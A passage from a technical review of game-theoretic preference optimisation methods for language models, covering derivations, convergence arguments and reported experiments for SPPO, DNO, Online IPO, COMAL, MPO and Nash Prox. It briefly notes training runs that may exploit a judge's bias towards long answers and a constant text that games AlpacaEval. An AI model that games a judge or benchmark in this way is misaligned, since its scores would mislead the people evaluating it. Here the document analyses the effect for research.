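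Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the proof depends on drawing both responses from the current policy. Their training loop doesn't quite do that, because it selects each pair from eight responses to the same prompt. It runs one knockout tournament to find the best response and another to find the worst, then compares the two and trains on the pair only if the supposed best response wins. This takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The contrast between best and worst probably makes each pair more informative, but these pairs aren't independent draws, so the loss no longer averages to the exact update.

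Wu and colleagues object to pairwise losses in general. A loss that depends only on the difference between two responses can fall while both become less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. The exact solution rules this out if each prompt has enough pairs, but not if it has only one. They cite earlier evidence that DPO training lowers the loser's probability and barely changes the winner's. SPPO avoids the problem by giving each response its own target, although those targets depend on the approximate constant.

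### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also cancels the normaliser but uses a different loss. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes both the theoretical method and the practical version, and reports an independent implementation of the latter.

For a pair of responses, let

Δ = P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)

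and let D be the change in the pair's log-probability ratio since the start of the round, divided by η. The exact update sets D = Δ. The theoretical loss is

−σ(Δ) · ln σ(D) − σ(−Δ) · ln σ(−D),

which is smallest when D = Δ. For A and B in the first round, Δ = 0.567 − 0.467 = 0.1 and σ(0.1) = 0.525, so the loss is smallest when the policy's implied preference for A is also 52.5%.

This still requires win rates, so the practical version, DNO-Prct, uses DPO's loss instead, which treats σ(Δ) as 1 for the better response. But win rates differ by at most 1, so σ(Δ) can't exceed about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply both differences by a common factor, which leaves the exact update unchanged, and keep only pairs with a large gap in quality.

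In Tsai and colleagues' implementation, one round works as follows.

1. Draw five responses per prompt from π_t and add a response from a stronger model, the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to rate all six together on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. Pair each response rated at least 5 with every response rated at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough when the policy's response beats the teacher's.
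4. Add some pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% of the previous round's and 15% of those from the round before.
5. Train with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference policy.

Repeated DPO can still lead towards the minmax winner in principle. If each round draws its pairs independently from π_t and fits them exactly, the fitted scores rank responses by their win rate against π_t. This follows from the earlier result linking Bradley–Terry scores to the Borda count. Each round therefore favours responses in the same order as multiplicative weights, although by different amounts. At a minmax winner, every response the policy gives wins half the time against the policy, so the fitted scores are equal and DPO leaves the policy unchanged.

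The teacher's ratings weaken this connection. Unlike win rates, ratings against a fixed list of criteria don't change with the policy, except through any effect the other five responses have on the teacher. If one response always gets the highest rating, repeated training makes it more likely.

### Online IPO and the self-play gradient

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, started from *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a method for fixed datasets. IPO aims for the highest win rate against the fixed policy μ that produced the data, minus τ · KL(π‖π_ref). A policy trained this way may beat μ and still lose to a third policy, as *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out. IPO minimises

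[g(winner) − g(loser) − 1/(2τ)]², where now g(y) = ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

*Online IPO* keeps the IPO loss but draws both responses from the current policy at every training step. It computes the gradient as if changing the policy would not change which responses are sampled.

Its average gradient is the self-play gradient for the regularised game. The expansion used for INPO, with 1/τ in place of η, turns the average loss into

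average of [g(y) − g(y')]² − (4/τ) · average of g(y) · [P(y ≻ π) − 1/2] + constant.

The reference policy is fixed, so ∇g(y) = ∇ ln π(y). Differentiating the first average gives 4 times the average of g(y) · ∇ ln π(y), minus a term that contains the average of ∇ ln π(y) alone. That average is zero, which leaves

∇loss = −(4/τ) · average of ∇ ln π(y) · [P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The bracketed term is the one in Nash-MD-PG with λ = 0, averaged over the opponent's responses. Gradient descent on the Online IPO loss therefore moves the policy in the self-play direction, scaled by 4/τ. When the policy is a table of probabilities, the gradient is zero only if the bracketed term has the same value for every response. Rearranging this condition gives the fixed-point equation for the regularised winner.

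The two methods can still behave differently in practice. Nash-MD-PG adjusts the probability of one response in each pair, while Online IPO adjusts both. Calandriello and colleagues prove that adjusting both reduces the noise in the gradient under a certain condition on the policy and the preferences. Zhang and colleagues object that knowing where the gradient is zero doesn't establish that training will reach that point.

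DPO doesn't have the same property when it trains on its own samples but keeps a fixed reference policy. Suppose there are only two responses and the first wins 80% of the time. With penalty τ, DPO sets the log-ratio of their probabilities, relative to the reference policy, to ln(0.8/0.2)/τ = 1.39/τ. For the regularised winner, this log-ratio is (0.8 − 0.5)/τ = 0.3/τ. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses the solutions agree only if the responses are evenly matched.

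They also tested a version called IPO-MD, which samples both responses from Nash-MD's geometric mixture. For the same λ, IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG have the same fixed point, which is a best reply to the mixture. The mixture is the regularised winner of a game with penalty τ/(1 − λ), which is about 14% larger than τ when λ = 0.125.

### What each method needs for a prompt

The table gives the settings in the main experiments. The last column lists the models whose probabilities appear in the loss, not including the judge.

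| Method | Responses | Judge calls | Models in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 5 | 10, one per pair | trained policy, π_t |
| INPO | 8 | 11 | trained policy, π_t, π_ref |
| DNO-Prct | 5, plus 1 from the teacher | 1 rating of all six | trained policy, π_t |
| Online IPO | 2 | 1 | trained policy, π_ref |

Online IPO has to generate and judge new responses at every step, although it appears to need the least computation of the four methods. Its main run took 30,000 steps with 32 prompts each, or 960,000 pairs of responses. The other three methods collect all their responses at the start of a round, so they can also compute the frozen models' probabilities once and store them. SPPO used about 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, for a total of about 300,000 responses and 600,000 comparisons, all made by a very small judge model.

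DNO-Prct needs a much stronger model. Tsai and colleagues recorded about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o for three rounds, roughly half to write the teacher's responses and half to produce ratings. The whole run took between 35 and 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

### The experiments, mostly from 2024

All these experiments, including those Tsai and colleagues published in 2026, used models and judges from 2024 or earlier. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. SPPO and INPO were compared with GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as both opponent and judge, so their figures aren't comparable with the others.

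| Method | Starting model | Judge in training | Before | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on examples | 8B preference model | 16.0% | 42.6% |
| DNO-Prct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 45.3% |
| DNO-Prct | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o | 6.8% | 18.4% |

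SPPO and DNO-Prct used the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a third in each round. INPO used a new set of prompts in each round.

Every method improved its starting model substantially, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the game formulation. Wu and colleagues' own repeated DPO runs on Mistral reached 22.3% after three rounds, 6.2 points below SPPO. But a public model that the company Snorkel had trained with repeated DPO, using the same starting model, prompts and judge, scored 26.4%, which reduces SPPO's lead by about two thirds.

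Zhang and colleagues compared the methods from a common starting point. When trained with the preference model as judge, repeated DPO scored 28.5%, SPPO 32.8% and INPO 42.6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, the scores were 29.6%, 29.2% and 37.8%. When trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model as judge, which can't produce cyclic preferences, repeated DPO scored 28.3% and INPO 37.6%. INPO's lead over repeated DPO was 9.3 points with this judge and 14.1 points with the one that allows cycles, so most of the lead probably has little to do with cyclic preferences. Removing the KL penalty towards the original reference policy lowered INPO's score only from 42.6% to 41.6%.

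The models lost little of their other skills in these runs. On six tests that included general knowledge and mathematics, INPO raised the average from 55.5 to 60.0, although the score on a set of difficult science questions fell slightly. On another set of six tests, SPPO barely changed Mistral's average, which went from 65.7 to 66.4. Wu and colleagues' DPO run lowered that average to 64.5, largely because the score on grade-school mathematics fell from 41.9 to 32.3.

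DNO-Prct depends heavily on the teacher's responses. In a separate set of runs on Llama, Tsai and colleagues found that removing them reduced the score from 43.9% to 37.0%, about the same as their ordinary DPO baseline. The ratings don't have to come from GPT-4o. When larger open models from the same family as the trained model served as judges, Llama kept 62% of the gain and Mistral kept 82%, though the researchers didn't record where the teacher's responses came from in those runs.

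Small differences between methods mean little at this scale. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Two of their Llama runs used the same two-point rating gap but different training scripts, and scored 43.9% and 37.7%. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points. Their SPPO run scored 31.3%, slightly below its starting model, but they draw no conclusion about SPPO from it because they had tuned only the learning rate.

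Calandriello and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on a narrower task, summarising news articles. They trained a 770-million-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge, then used PaLM 2 to compare the summaries. They trained each method three times and compared every run with every run of the other methods on 2,000 prompts. Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against online DPO, 62.1% against Nash-MD-PG and 79.1% against RLHF. It won 51.5% against IPO-MD, a margin within the variation between runs.

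The result against RLHF is probably too favourable, because the researchers fixed one RLHF policy after 10,000 steps, then chose every other method's settings and training length (up to 30,000 steps) by how well it did against that policy. The results against the other methods are less affected, since all of them went through the same selection.

### Other penalties and more opponents

RSPO (2025), one of two later methods that change the game, keeps self-play but tests penalties other than the usual KL(π‖π_ref). The usual penalty stays bounded as the policy's probability for a response falls to zero, while the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), grows without limit. For example, with two responses and a uniform reference policy, reducing the second response's probability from 1% to 0.01% raises KL(π‖π_ref) only from 0.64 to 0.69, but raises KL(π_ref‖π) from 1.61 to 3.91. A reversed penalty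 therefore keeps more of the reference policy's variety, including its bad responses.

Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization, presented at ICLR in 2026, extends the game from two players to several. If a policy's payoff is its average win rate against several opponents, facing all of them is the same as facing their mixture. If those opponents are earlier versions of the policy, this closely resembles fictitious play. The extra players change the target only if the payoff depends on the whole group in some other way, for example if the judge picks one winner from all the responses.

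### Benchmark scores and the duality gap

A benchmark measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, while the duality gap depends on the strongest opponent, so a policy's benchmark score can improve while its gap gets worse. Suppose the benchmark opponent always answers B. A policy that always answers A scores 80% and has a gap of 0.2, while the minmax winner scores 50% and has a gap of zero. Training that moved from the minmax winner to always answering A would raise the benchmark score by 30 points, even though the gap would grow.

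A win rate does give a lower bound on the gap. If some opponent beats a policy with probability p, the policy's gap is at least 2p − 1. Before SPPO training, GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat Mistral's in 85.3% of comparisons without the length adjustment, so the gap was at least 0.71 under that judge. After training, the figure was 69.0%, which lowers the bound to 0.38. The gap may have fallen by more, by less or not at all, because another opponent may do better than GPT-4 Turbo. A small model may also be unable to imitate GPT-4 Turbo, in which case the bound is weak evidence of how well the training solved the game among policies it can represent.

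Comparisons between all the trained policies give more information. In Calandriello and colleagues' experiment, the strongest opponent of Nash-MD-PG was Online IPO, which puts its gap at 0.24 or more under PaLM 2. The gap is at least 0.22 for online DPO and at least 0.03 for IPO-MD. No opponent beat Online IPO on average, so the lower bound on its gap is zero. Calandriello and colleagues conclude that Online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods. The comparisons are reasonable evidence for a ranking of the six methods, but they don't put an upper bound on any method's gap.

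Testing whether a policy has reached the equilibrium also requires judging it by the preferences that define the game, which for SPPO are PairRM's. When Wu and colleagues compared their policies using PairRM, SPPO beat repeated IPO in the first two rounds and lost to it in the third. They suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers, since its final responses averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's averaged 2,163. If so, SPPO may be the better assistant, but its loss still means that its final policy wasn't a minmax winner under the preferences it was trained on.

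A second result from the same paper supports this. Drawing 16 responses from the final SPPO policy and keeping the one PairRM ranked highest raised its length-adjusted score from 28.5% to 32.1%. If the policy were an exact minmax winner under PairRM's preferences, none of its own samples would beat it under those preferences. The gain is only indirect evidence because GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark, but a similar test judged by PairRM would take little compute and could reveal a stronger opponent.

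Long answers affect the benchmarks too. Over three rounds of DNO-Prct, Llama's average response grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters and Mistral's from 1,375 to 7,506. AlpacaEval corrects for length statistically, but Tsai and colleagues didn't check whether the correction works for responses as long as Mistral's. They also cite a demonstration that a program can reach a length-adjusted score of 86.5% by always returning the same specially constructed text. In their main runs, GPT-4o supplied the teacher's responses, rated the candidates, served as an opponent and judged the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from sounding like GPT-4o.

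A method can score well without being formulated as a game. Tsai and colleagues note that SimPO, which trains on a fixed dataset and gives every response a score, reached 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard. That is slightly above INPO's 42.6%, although SimPO started from a different version of Llama-3-8B.

The researchers did not train a new policy specifically to beat the finished one in any of these experiments. Such a policy would be an approximate best response, and its win rate would give a much tighter lower bound on the gap. Tsai and colleagues add that they didn't test circular preferences or evaluate the mixture of all rounds, the policy that the theory behind Direct Nash Optimization covers.

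## Why plain self-play does not settle, and the moving reference policy (2024 to 2026)

On A, B and C, plain self-play circled the minmax winner while the average of its policies approached the winner. A different step size or starting point would not have stopped the circling, because each exact multiplicative weights step moves the policy further from the winner whenever the winner gives every response nonzero probability.

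A KL penalty damps the circling, but the regularised game has a different winner. One remedy is to solve a regularised game, make its solution the new reference policy, and repeat. The final policy then approaches the winner of the original game, even if the penalty stays fixed.

### Every step leads away

Let π\* be a minmax winner and let D_t = KL(π\*‖π_t) be its distance from π_t, the policy in round t. The self-play update multiplies each π_t(y) by exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) and divides by the normalizing constant Z_t.

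1. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging under π\* gives

   D_{t+1} − D_t = ln Z_t − η · P(π\* ≻ π_t).

2. A minmax winner ties with every response that it ever gives. If π\* gives every response some probability, it therefore ties with everything, so P(π\* ≻ π_t) = 1/2 and

   D_{t+1} − D_t = ln Σ_y π_t(y) · exp(η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2]).

3. The exponents average to zero under π_t, because a policy has a win rate of 1/2 against itself. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, which here is e⁰ = 1. The logarithm is therefore never negative.

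It is zero only when every response wins exactly half the time against π_t, and then π_t is already a minmax winner.

On A, B and C with η = 1, the first step from the uniform policy raises the distance from 0.0872 to 0.0883, and by round 70 it is about 0.15. For small η, each step increases the distance by about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. Halving η cuts the increase per step to a quarter, but the policy needs twice as many steps to move as far. Smaller steps therefore slow the drift but don't reverse it.

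If the winner gives some responses zero probability, P(π\* ≻ π_t) can exceed 1/2, which moves the policy closer to the winner. Self-play finds a Condorcet winner this way. The winner for a language model presumably gives zero probability to nearly all possible strings, so early training can approach it by making bad responses less likely. Once those responses are rare, the proof applies approximately to the ones that remain.

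### Why the average still converges

Adding up the updates over T rounds gives an exact formula for how well any response does against the average policy π̄:

P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 = [ln(π_{T+1}(y)/π₁(y)) + D_{T+1} − D₁] / (ηT).

The growing distance appears on the right-hand side, but it is divided by the number of rounds. After 69 rounds on A, B and C, the distance has risen by about 0.06, and the rise in B's probability from 0.33 to 0.40 adds another 0.17. B therefore beats the average policy by only (0.17 + 0.06)/69, or about 0.003, even though the current policy is further from the winner than the uniform policy was.

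With a constant step size η, the distance can grow by up to η²/8 per round, so the average may stop short of the winner by up to η/8. This is the same η/8 as in the regret bound.

### Solve, move the reference, repeat

Suppose the current reference policy is π_k and the next policy π_{k+1} is the exact winner of the game regularised towards it. By the fixed-point equation,

π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_{k+1})/τ) / Z.

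This is the self-play update with η = 1/τ, except that it uses win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. Optimisation theorists call this kind of update the *proximal point method* and have studied it since the 1970s.

The change of opponent reverses the drift. Averaging the logarithm of the update under π\*, as before, gives

KL(π\*‖π_{k+1}) = KL(π\*‖π_k) + ln Z − P(π\* ≻ π_{k+1})/τ.

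Averaging it under π_{k+1} instead, which ties with itself, gives

KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) = 1/(2τ) − ln Z.

Using the second equation to eliminate ln Z from the first,

KL(π\*‖π_{k+1}) = KL(π\*‖π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) − [P(π\* ≻ π_{k+1}) − 1/2]/τ.

No policy beats π\* more than half the time, so the last bracket is never negative, and

KL(π\*‖π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π\*‖π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k).

Each outer step reduces the policy's distance to the winner by at least the length of the step. With τ = 1, the first step on A, B and C lowers the distance from 0.0872 to 0.0861, almost exactly as much as the plain step with η = 1 raised it. A weaker penalty allows longer steps. With τ = 0.1, the first step reaches the regularised winner from the earlier table, and the next steps continue towards the true winner.

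| Outer steps | A, B, C | Distance to the winner | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.087 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.37 | 0.038 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.43, 0.13, 0.44 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.37, 0.12, 0.51 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.13, 0.54 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

With a moving reference policy, the policies still circle the winner, but they spiral inwards. A fixed reference policy would need τ of about 0.05 to reach the last gap in the table. For long responses, it would need a tiny τ, whereas a moving reference can keep τ unchanged. However, every outer step requires solving a game.

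### COMAL

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) applied this scheme to language models in *COMAL*. They call it a meta-algorithm because any method that solves a regularised game can be used for the inner step. Their implementation uses INPO. The results here come from the 2024 version of the paper, which was later published at ICLR (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026).

With exact inner solutions, the sequence of policies provably converges to a minmax winner of the original game. The step lengths KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) add up to at most the starting distance, so they shrink to zero. In the limit, the policy is its own best reply with itself as the reference, so every response it gives has the same win rate. If it assigns positive probability to every possible response, it is a minmax winner.

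The theorem assumes that some minmax winner gives positive probability to every response that the starting policy can give. Liu and colleagues call this assumption mild, and it is weaker than those behind INPO and Direct Nash Optimization, which bound how far the policy's log-probabilities can move. But a language model gives every string some probability, so the assumption would require even gibberish to tie with the minmax winner. It also rules out any game with a Condorcet winner if the starting policy can give any other response.

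The method still converges when there is a Condorcet winner, because the term dropped from the inequality is positive until the policy always gives the winning response. The assumption is therefore partly a limitation of the proof. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't bound the number of outer steps needed.

For the inner game, mirror descent with step size η ≤ τ/(τ² + 1/2) provably multiplies the distance to the regularised winner by at most 1 − ητ/2 per step. At the largest allowed step size, this bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in distance after about 470 inner steps with τ = 0.1 and about 46,000 with τ = 0.01. A smaller τ therefore makes each outer step larger but requires many more inner steps to guarantee the same accuracy.

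In practice, training has to stop before it solves the inner problem exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that the method still converges if the error in outer step t, measured as a KL divergence from the exact solution, is at most c²/(9t⁴). The errors must shrink quickly because nothing in the original game corrects them. Near the winner, each outer step gains very little, so a fixed error could cancel the gain.

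The constant c depends on the game and can be extremely small. For A, B and C, starting from the uniform policy, the first inner solution must be accurate to about 10^−30. Inner errors shrink geometrically, so this takes only about 6,700 inner steps with τ = 0.1, which is easy for a table of three numbers. For a language model, c shrinks exponentially with the reciprocal of the winner's smallest probability, so the condition has no practical use as a stopping rule.

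### Magnetic Preference Optimization

In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) use the same outer loop and call the reference policy a magnet. Their inner solver, *magnetic mirror descent*, maximises the win rate against the current policy, with one penalty for moving away from the magnet and another for moving away from the current policy. If the step size η is small enough, each step divides the distance to the regularised winner by at least 1 + ητ.

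According to the abstract, the method converges to the original winner and "attains a linear convergence rate", meaning that errors shrink geometrically. That rate applies only to the inner game. For the outer loop, Wang and colleagues prove convergence if each inner solution is exact. A further theorem covers a magnet that moves after a fixed number of inner steps, but its proof lets that number go to infinity. They also state a bound on the duality gap that falls like 1/√N after N outer steps, but the proof measures distance with squared differences, while the algorithm uses KL divergence.

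The practical algorithm departs from the theory in a more important way. To keep only one extra model in memory, it uses the magnet as the opponent too, and replaces both at the same time. Within each stage, the policy therefore trains against a fixed opponent with a penalty for leaving that same opponent. The exact solution of this problem is

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_old)/τ),

which is plain self-play with η = 1/τ, the update that leads away from the winner. On A, B and C with τ = 0.1, one completed stage raises the distance from 0.087 to 0.207, while the true proximal step lowers it to 0.038. Stopping a stage early makes the move smaller but doesn't supply the missing ingredient, which is an opponent that moves during the stage. (Extragradient methods, the next family of algorithms, add one more reply to correct for this.)

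### Nash Prox

Tiapkin and colleagues instead use the proximal point method to find the winner of a game with a fixed reference policy and a fixed penalty τ, on the grounds that developers want the model to stay near its starting point. They use a moving reference in addition to the fixed one to stabilise training.

They start with the simplest possible method, a self-play policy gradient. It draws y and y' from the current policy, gets one verdict v (1 if y wins and 0 if it loses), and moves the parameters in the direction

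[∇ ln π(y) − ∇ ln π(y')] · [v − 1/2 − τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ ln(π(y')/π_ref(y'))].

The gradient of the Online IPO loss for the same pair and verdict is this expression times −2/τ. Calandriello and colleagues had shown that the two methods agree on average. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that they agree on every sampled pair, apart from scaling and the clipping of very large values. Anything they prove about the policy gradient therefore also applies to a clipped version of Online IPO.

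Their guarantee applies to the parameters of a policy, which is closer to real training than a guarantee for a table of probabilities. It requires the penalty to satisfy

τ · m ≥ G².

Here G limits how fast the policy's probabilities can change as its parameters move, and m measures how large the gradient must be when the policy is far from its best reply. The condition is needed because each update also changes the opponent. If the policy moves a long way for a small gain, its best reply can move further than the policy has improved. A strong penalty makes the best reply less sensitive to changes in the opponent.

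When the condition holds and the gradients are exact, the error shrinks geometrically. With sampled verdicts, the batch size has to grow during training, because noise in one update also moves the target for the next. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for a table with a single prompt and 1/ε⁴ in a more general setting with many prompts. For a table, the smallest penalty allowed depends on the smallest reference probability, which suggests that the condition would be very hard to meet for long responses. Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether the condition is necessary or only an artefact of their analysis.

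Each step of the outer loop penalises the policy with weight τ for moving away from the original reference policy π_ref, and with an additional weight τ' for moving away from the previous outer policy π_k. This is equivalent to one regularised game with penalty weight τ + τ' and a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_k as the reference. A large enough τ' makes every inner game stable, even if τ is small.

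Each exact outer step divides the distance to the regularised winner by at least 1 + τ/(2τ'). With τ' = 10τ, the ratio used in the experiments, the distance halves in about 14 outer steps or fewer. A larger τ' makes the inner games easier to solve but increases the number of outer steps.

Solving the inner games approximately does less harm here than in COMAL. At an exact solution, every response has the same win rate minus penalties, so the spread of these values measures the error. If half the spread is at most s, the distance eventually levels off at no more than 2s²/τ². The errors don't have to shrink over time, because the fixed penalty keeps pulling the policy towards the same target. But this bound becomes useless when τ is small. With s = 0.01, it is 0.02 for τ = 0.1 and 2 for τ = 0.01.

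The full method has the same sample requirements as the policy gradient and needs no stability condition, but it still relies on the other assumptions about how the policy depends on its parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues verify these assumptions for tabular policies and for a class of policies with well-behaved gradients, but not for large language models.

*Nash Prox*, the practical version, doesn't run separate outer steps. It keeps a target network whose parameters are a moving average,

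θ_target ← (1 − κ) · θ_target + κ · θ,

and penalises divergence from this target as well as from π_ref. With κ = 0.01, the target takes about 100 updates to catch up, so those updates play the role of one outer step. In the experiments on small games, κ started high and fell as training went on. The moving average avoids having to decide when an inner game is finished, but the theorem covers policies that solve the inner games approximately, and an average of parameters need not do that.

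### Small games

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on a three-response cycle with pairwise probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, where the exact winner is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). All methods started from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

Repeated DPO jumped between policies that each almost always gave a single response. Each round trained it towards the response that beat the previous favourite, and no response beats all the others. Repeated IPO, which is mirror descent when each fit is exact, circled the winner, and so did SPPO, even though it approximates the normaliser. INPO converged to the regularised winner, and only COMAL reached the exact one. The researchers gave every method enough samples to make noise negligible, so the experiment tests the updates themselves but doesn't show how well they work when training is noisy.

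Tiapkin and colleagues used a harder synthetic game, with a small neural network and preferences that depended on a random context. Nash Prox had the lowest error over 25 runs, ahead of Online IPO, Nash-MD and the extragradient method EGPO, while Online DPO diverged. The error of every competing method rose at times during training. This fits the worry about weak penalties, although rising error alone doesn't show that a policy is cycling.

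### Language models

Liu and colleagues also ran the longest of the language model experiments. They trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations of about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts each, for a total of up to seven passes through the prompt set. Each iteration took about five hours on eight GPUs. The same 8-billion-parameter preference model judged both the training pairs and the final comparisons, so the test measures success in the game the methods were trained on.

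COMAL was identical to INPO for the first two passes, then replaced the reference policy at the start of the third. Its win rate kept improving until the sixth pass, while INPO's began to fall after the fifth. The table shows how often COMAL's best checkpoint beat each other method's best checkpoint.

| Opponent | COMAL's win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 70.6% |
| IPO, one pass | 68.8% |
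| Repeated IPO | 55.9% |
| INPO, larger penalty | 55.2% |
| INPO, smaller penalty | 51.3% |

COMAL's lead over the better version of INPO could be chance, although the researchers stress that every figure is above 50%. The percentages match a test set of 805 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The improvement after the second pass could also come partly from smaller, steadier steps, because the researchers made the penalty for leaving the current policy five times as large when they moved the reference.

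Wang and colleagues used Magnetic Preference Optimization to train Gemma-2B on safety prompts in three stages, with a new opponent in each. A separate model scored the responses for harmfulness, with lower scores being safer. On one dataset, the score fell from 6.37 before training to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after the first, second and third stages. Training on the same number of prompts without replacing the opponent lowered it only to −4.18. When GPT-4o compared the final model with the starting model, it preferred the final model in 79.5% of comparisons and the starting model in 9.6%, with the rest tied. The model trained without replacing the opponent won 30.1% of its comparisons with the starting model.

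These large differences agree with the poor results Munos and colleagues got from training against a fixed starting model. Replacing the opponent helps even when preferences have no cycles, so the experiment is stronger evidence for self-play in general than for convergence to the exact winner. Wang and colleagues also found that fixing only the reference policy hurt performance. They take this to confirm the theory, but a fixed reference also limits how far the policy can move towards whatever the judge rewards.

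Implementation details mattered about as much. Subtracting the penalty from the reward is equivalent in theory to adding it to the loss, but the variant that did so reached −4.81 instead of −11.38. That variant also used a penalty coefficient ten times smaller, so the placement of the penalty may not account for the whole difference. Four stages of training improved general skills only modestly, raising Llama-3-8B's average on six difficult benchmarks from 33.16 to 33.95.

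Tiapkin and colleagues compared Nash Prox with Online IPO and Online DPO on Gemma-3-4B, using a 2-billion-parameter judge for training and a 27-billion-parameter model for evaluation. Nash Prox beat Online IPO in 56.3% of comparisons and Online DPO in 53.4% (±1.7 points at 99.9% confidence). The comparison with Online IPO is more informative because the main difference between the two methods is the penalty towards the moving target. The researchers left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that the existing implementations would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

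Online DPO also beat Online IPO, 52.8% to 47.2%, even though Online DPO had diverged on the synthetic game. If cycles were the main difficulty in this training run, we would expect Online IPO to win.

### Has anyone seen a language model cycle?

Neural networks cycle when the game is circular enough, as Swamy and colleagues' simulated robot did. Wang and colleagues also show standard deep reinforcement learning methods failing to settle in Kuhn poker, a tiny card game. None of the language model experiments covered here shows this behaviour.

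Repeated IPO comes closest to cycling. In Liu and colleagues' runs, it improved fastest at first but fell behind the other methods after one pass through the prompts, while its responses grew rapidly longer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to inherent instability. But the steady growth in length looks more like drift in one direction, perhaps towards a bias in the judge, than a return to earlier behaviour. The win rates between the best checkpoints also fit a single ranking, as do those in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiment.

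Most runs are also too short to show whether self-play cycles. Near the winner of the A, B and C game, one cycle takes about 63/η rounds, and many language model experiments stop after three rounds. Large steps could produce a cycle within a few rounds, but a network trained by gradient descent rarely completes the exact update.

A direct test for cycling would compare checkpoints from a single run with each other. In a cycle, a late checkpoint would lose to an early one that intermediate checkpoints had beaten. Comparing all pairs from a 42-iteration run would take 861 matches, or about 693,000 comparisons on 805 prompts, which is only slightly more than SPPO's three rounds of training used. Liu and colleagues instead compared each checkpoint with the best checkpoint of every method and averaged the results, which would hide a cycle.

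## Optimistic and extragradient updates (2025 to 2026)

A proximal step uses win rates against the policy that it is about to produce, so each outer step of COMAL requires solving a game. Two other corrections need less computation and replace those unknown win rates with an estimate. The *extragradient* update takes a trial step to estimate how the opponent's policy will change, and the *optimistic* update forecasts from recent rounds. Both ideas are older than language models, and researchers have been adapting them to preference games since 2025.

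### Trial steps and forecasts

Each round of the extragradient update has two steps:

trial: π̂_t(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))
real: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̂_t))

The trial step is an ordinary self-play update from π_t. The real step also starts from π_t but uses win rates against the trial policy.

The optimistic update avoids the trial by assuming that the last round's win rates will repeat. It keeps a running policy π'_t built from actual results and adds the forecast on top:

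π_t(y) ∝ π'_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t−1}))
π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, writes the method as a single formula, which in the notation used here is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]).

The optimistic update counts the latest win rates twice, once as a result and once as a forecast, and subtracts the previous forecast. On A, B and C with η = 1, it gives the same second-round policy as plain self-play. For the next step, plain self-play uses the latest win rates, 0.471 for C and 0.458 for B. The optimistic update continues the trend from the first round, when both were 0.467, and uses 0.476 for C and 0.449 for B.

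### Why the correction points inward

Suppose that the minmax winner π\* gives every response some probability. The proof that plain self-play drifts outward needs only one change for the extragradient update, which is to replace the opponent π_t with π̂_t. If D_t is again KL(π\*‖π_t), then

D_{t+1} − D_t = ln Σ_y π_t(y) · exp(η · [P(y ≻ π̂_t) − 1/2]).

In plain self-play, the exponents average to zero because a policy ties with itself. Here their average is η · [P(π_t ≻ π̂_t) − 1/2], which is negative because the trial policy favours responses that beat π_t. For small η, this average is about −η² times the variance of the win rates, and the curvature of the exponential offsets half of it. The distance therefore falls by about η²/2 times the variance, the same amount by which plain self-play raises it.

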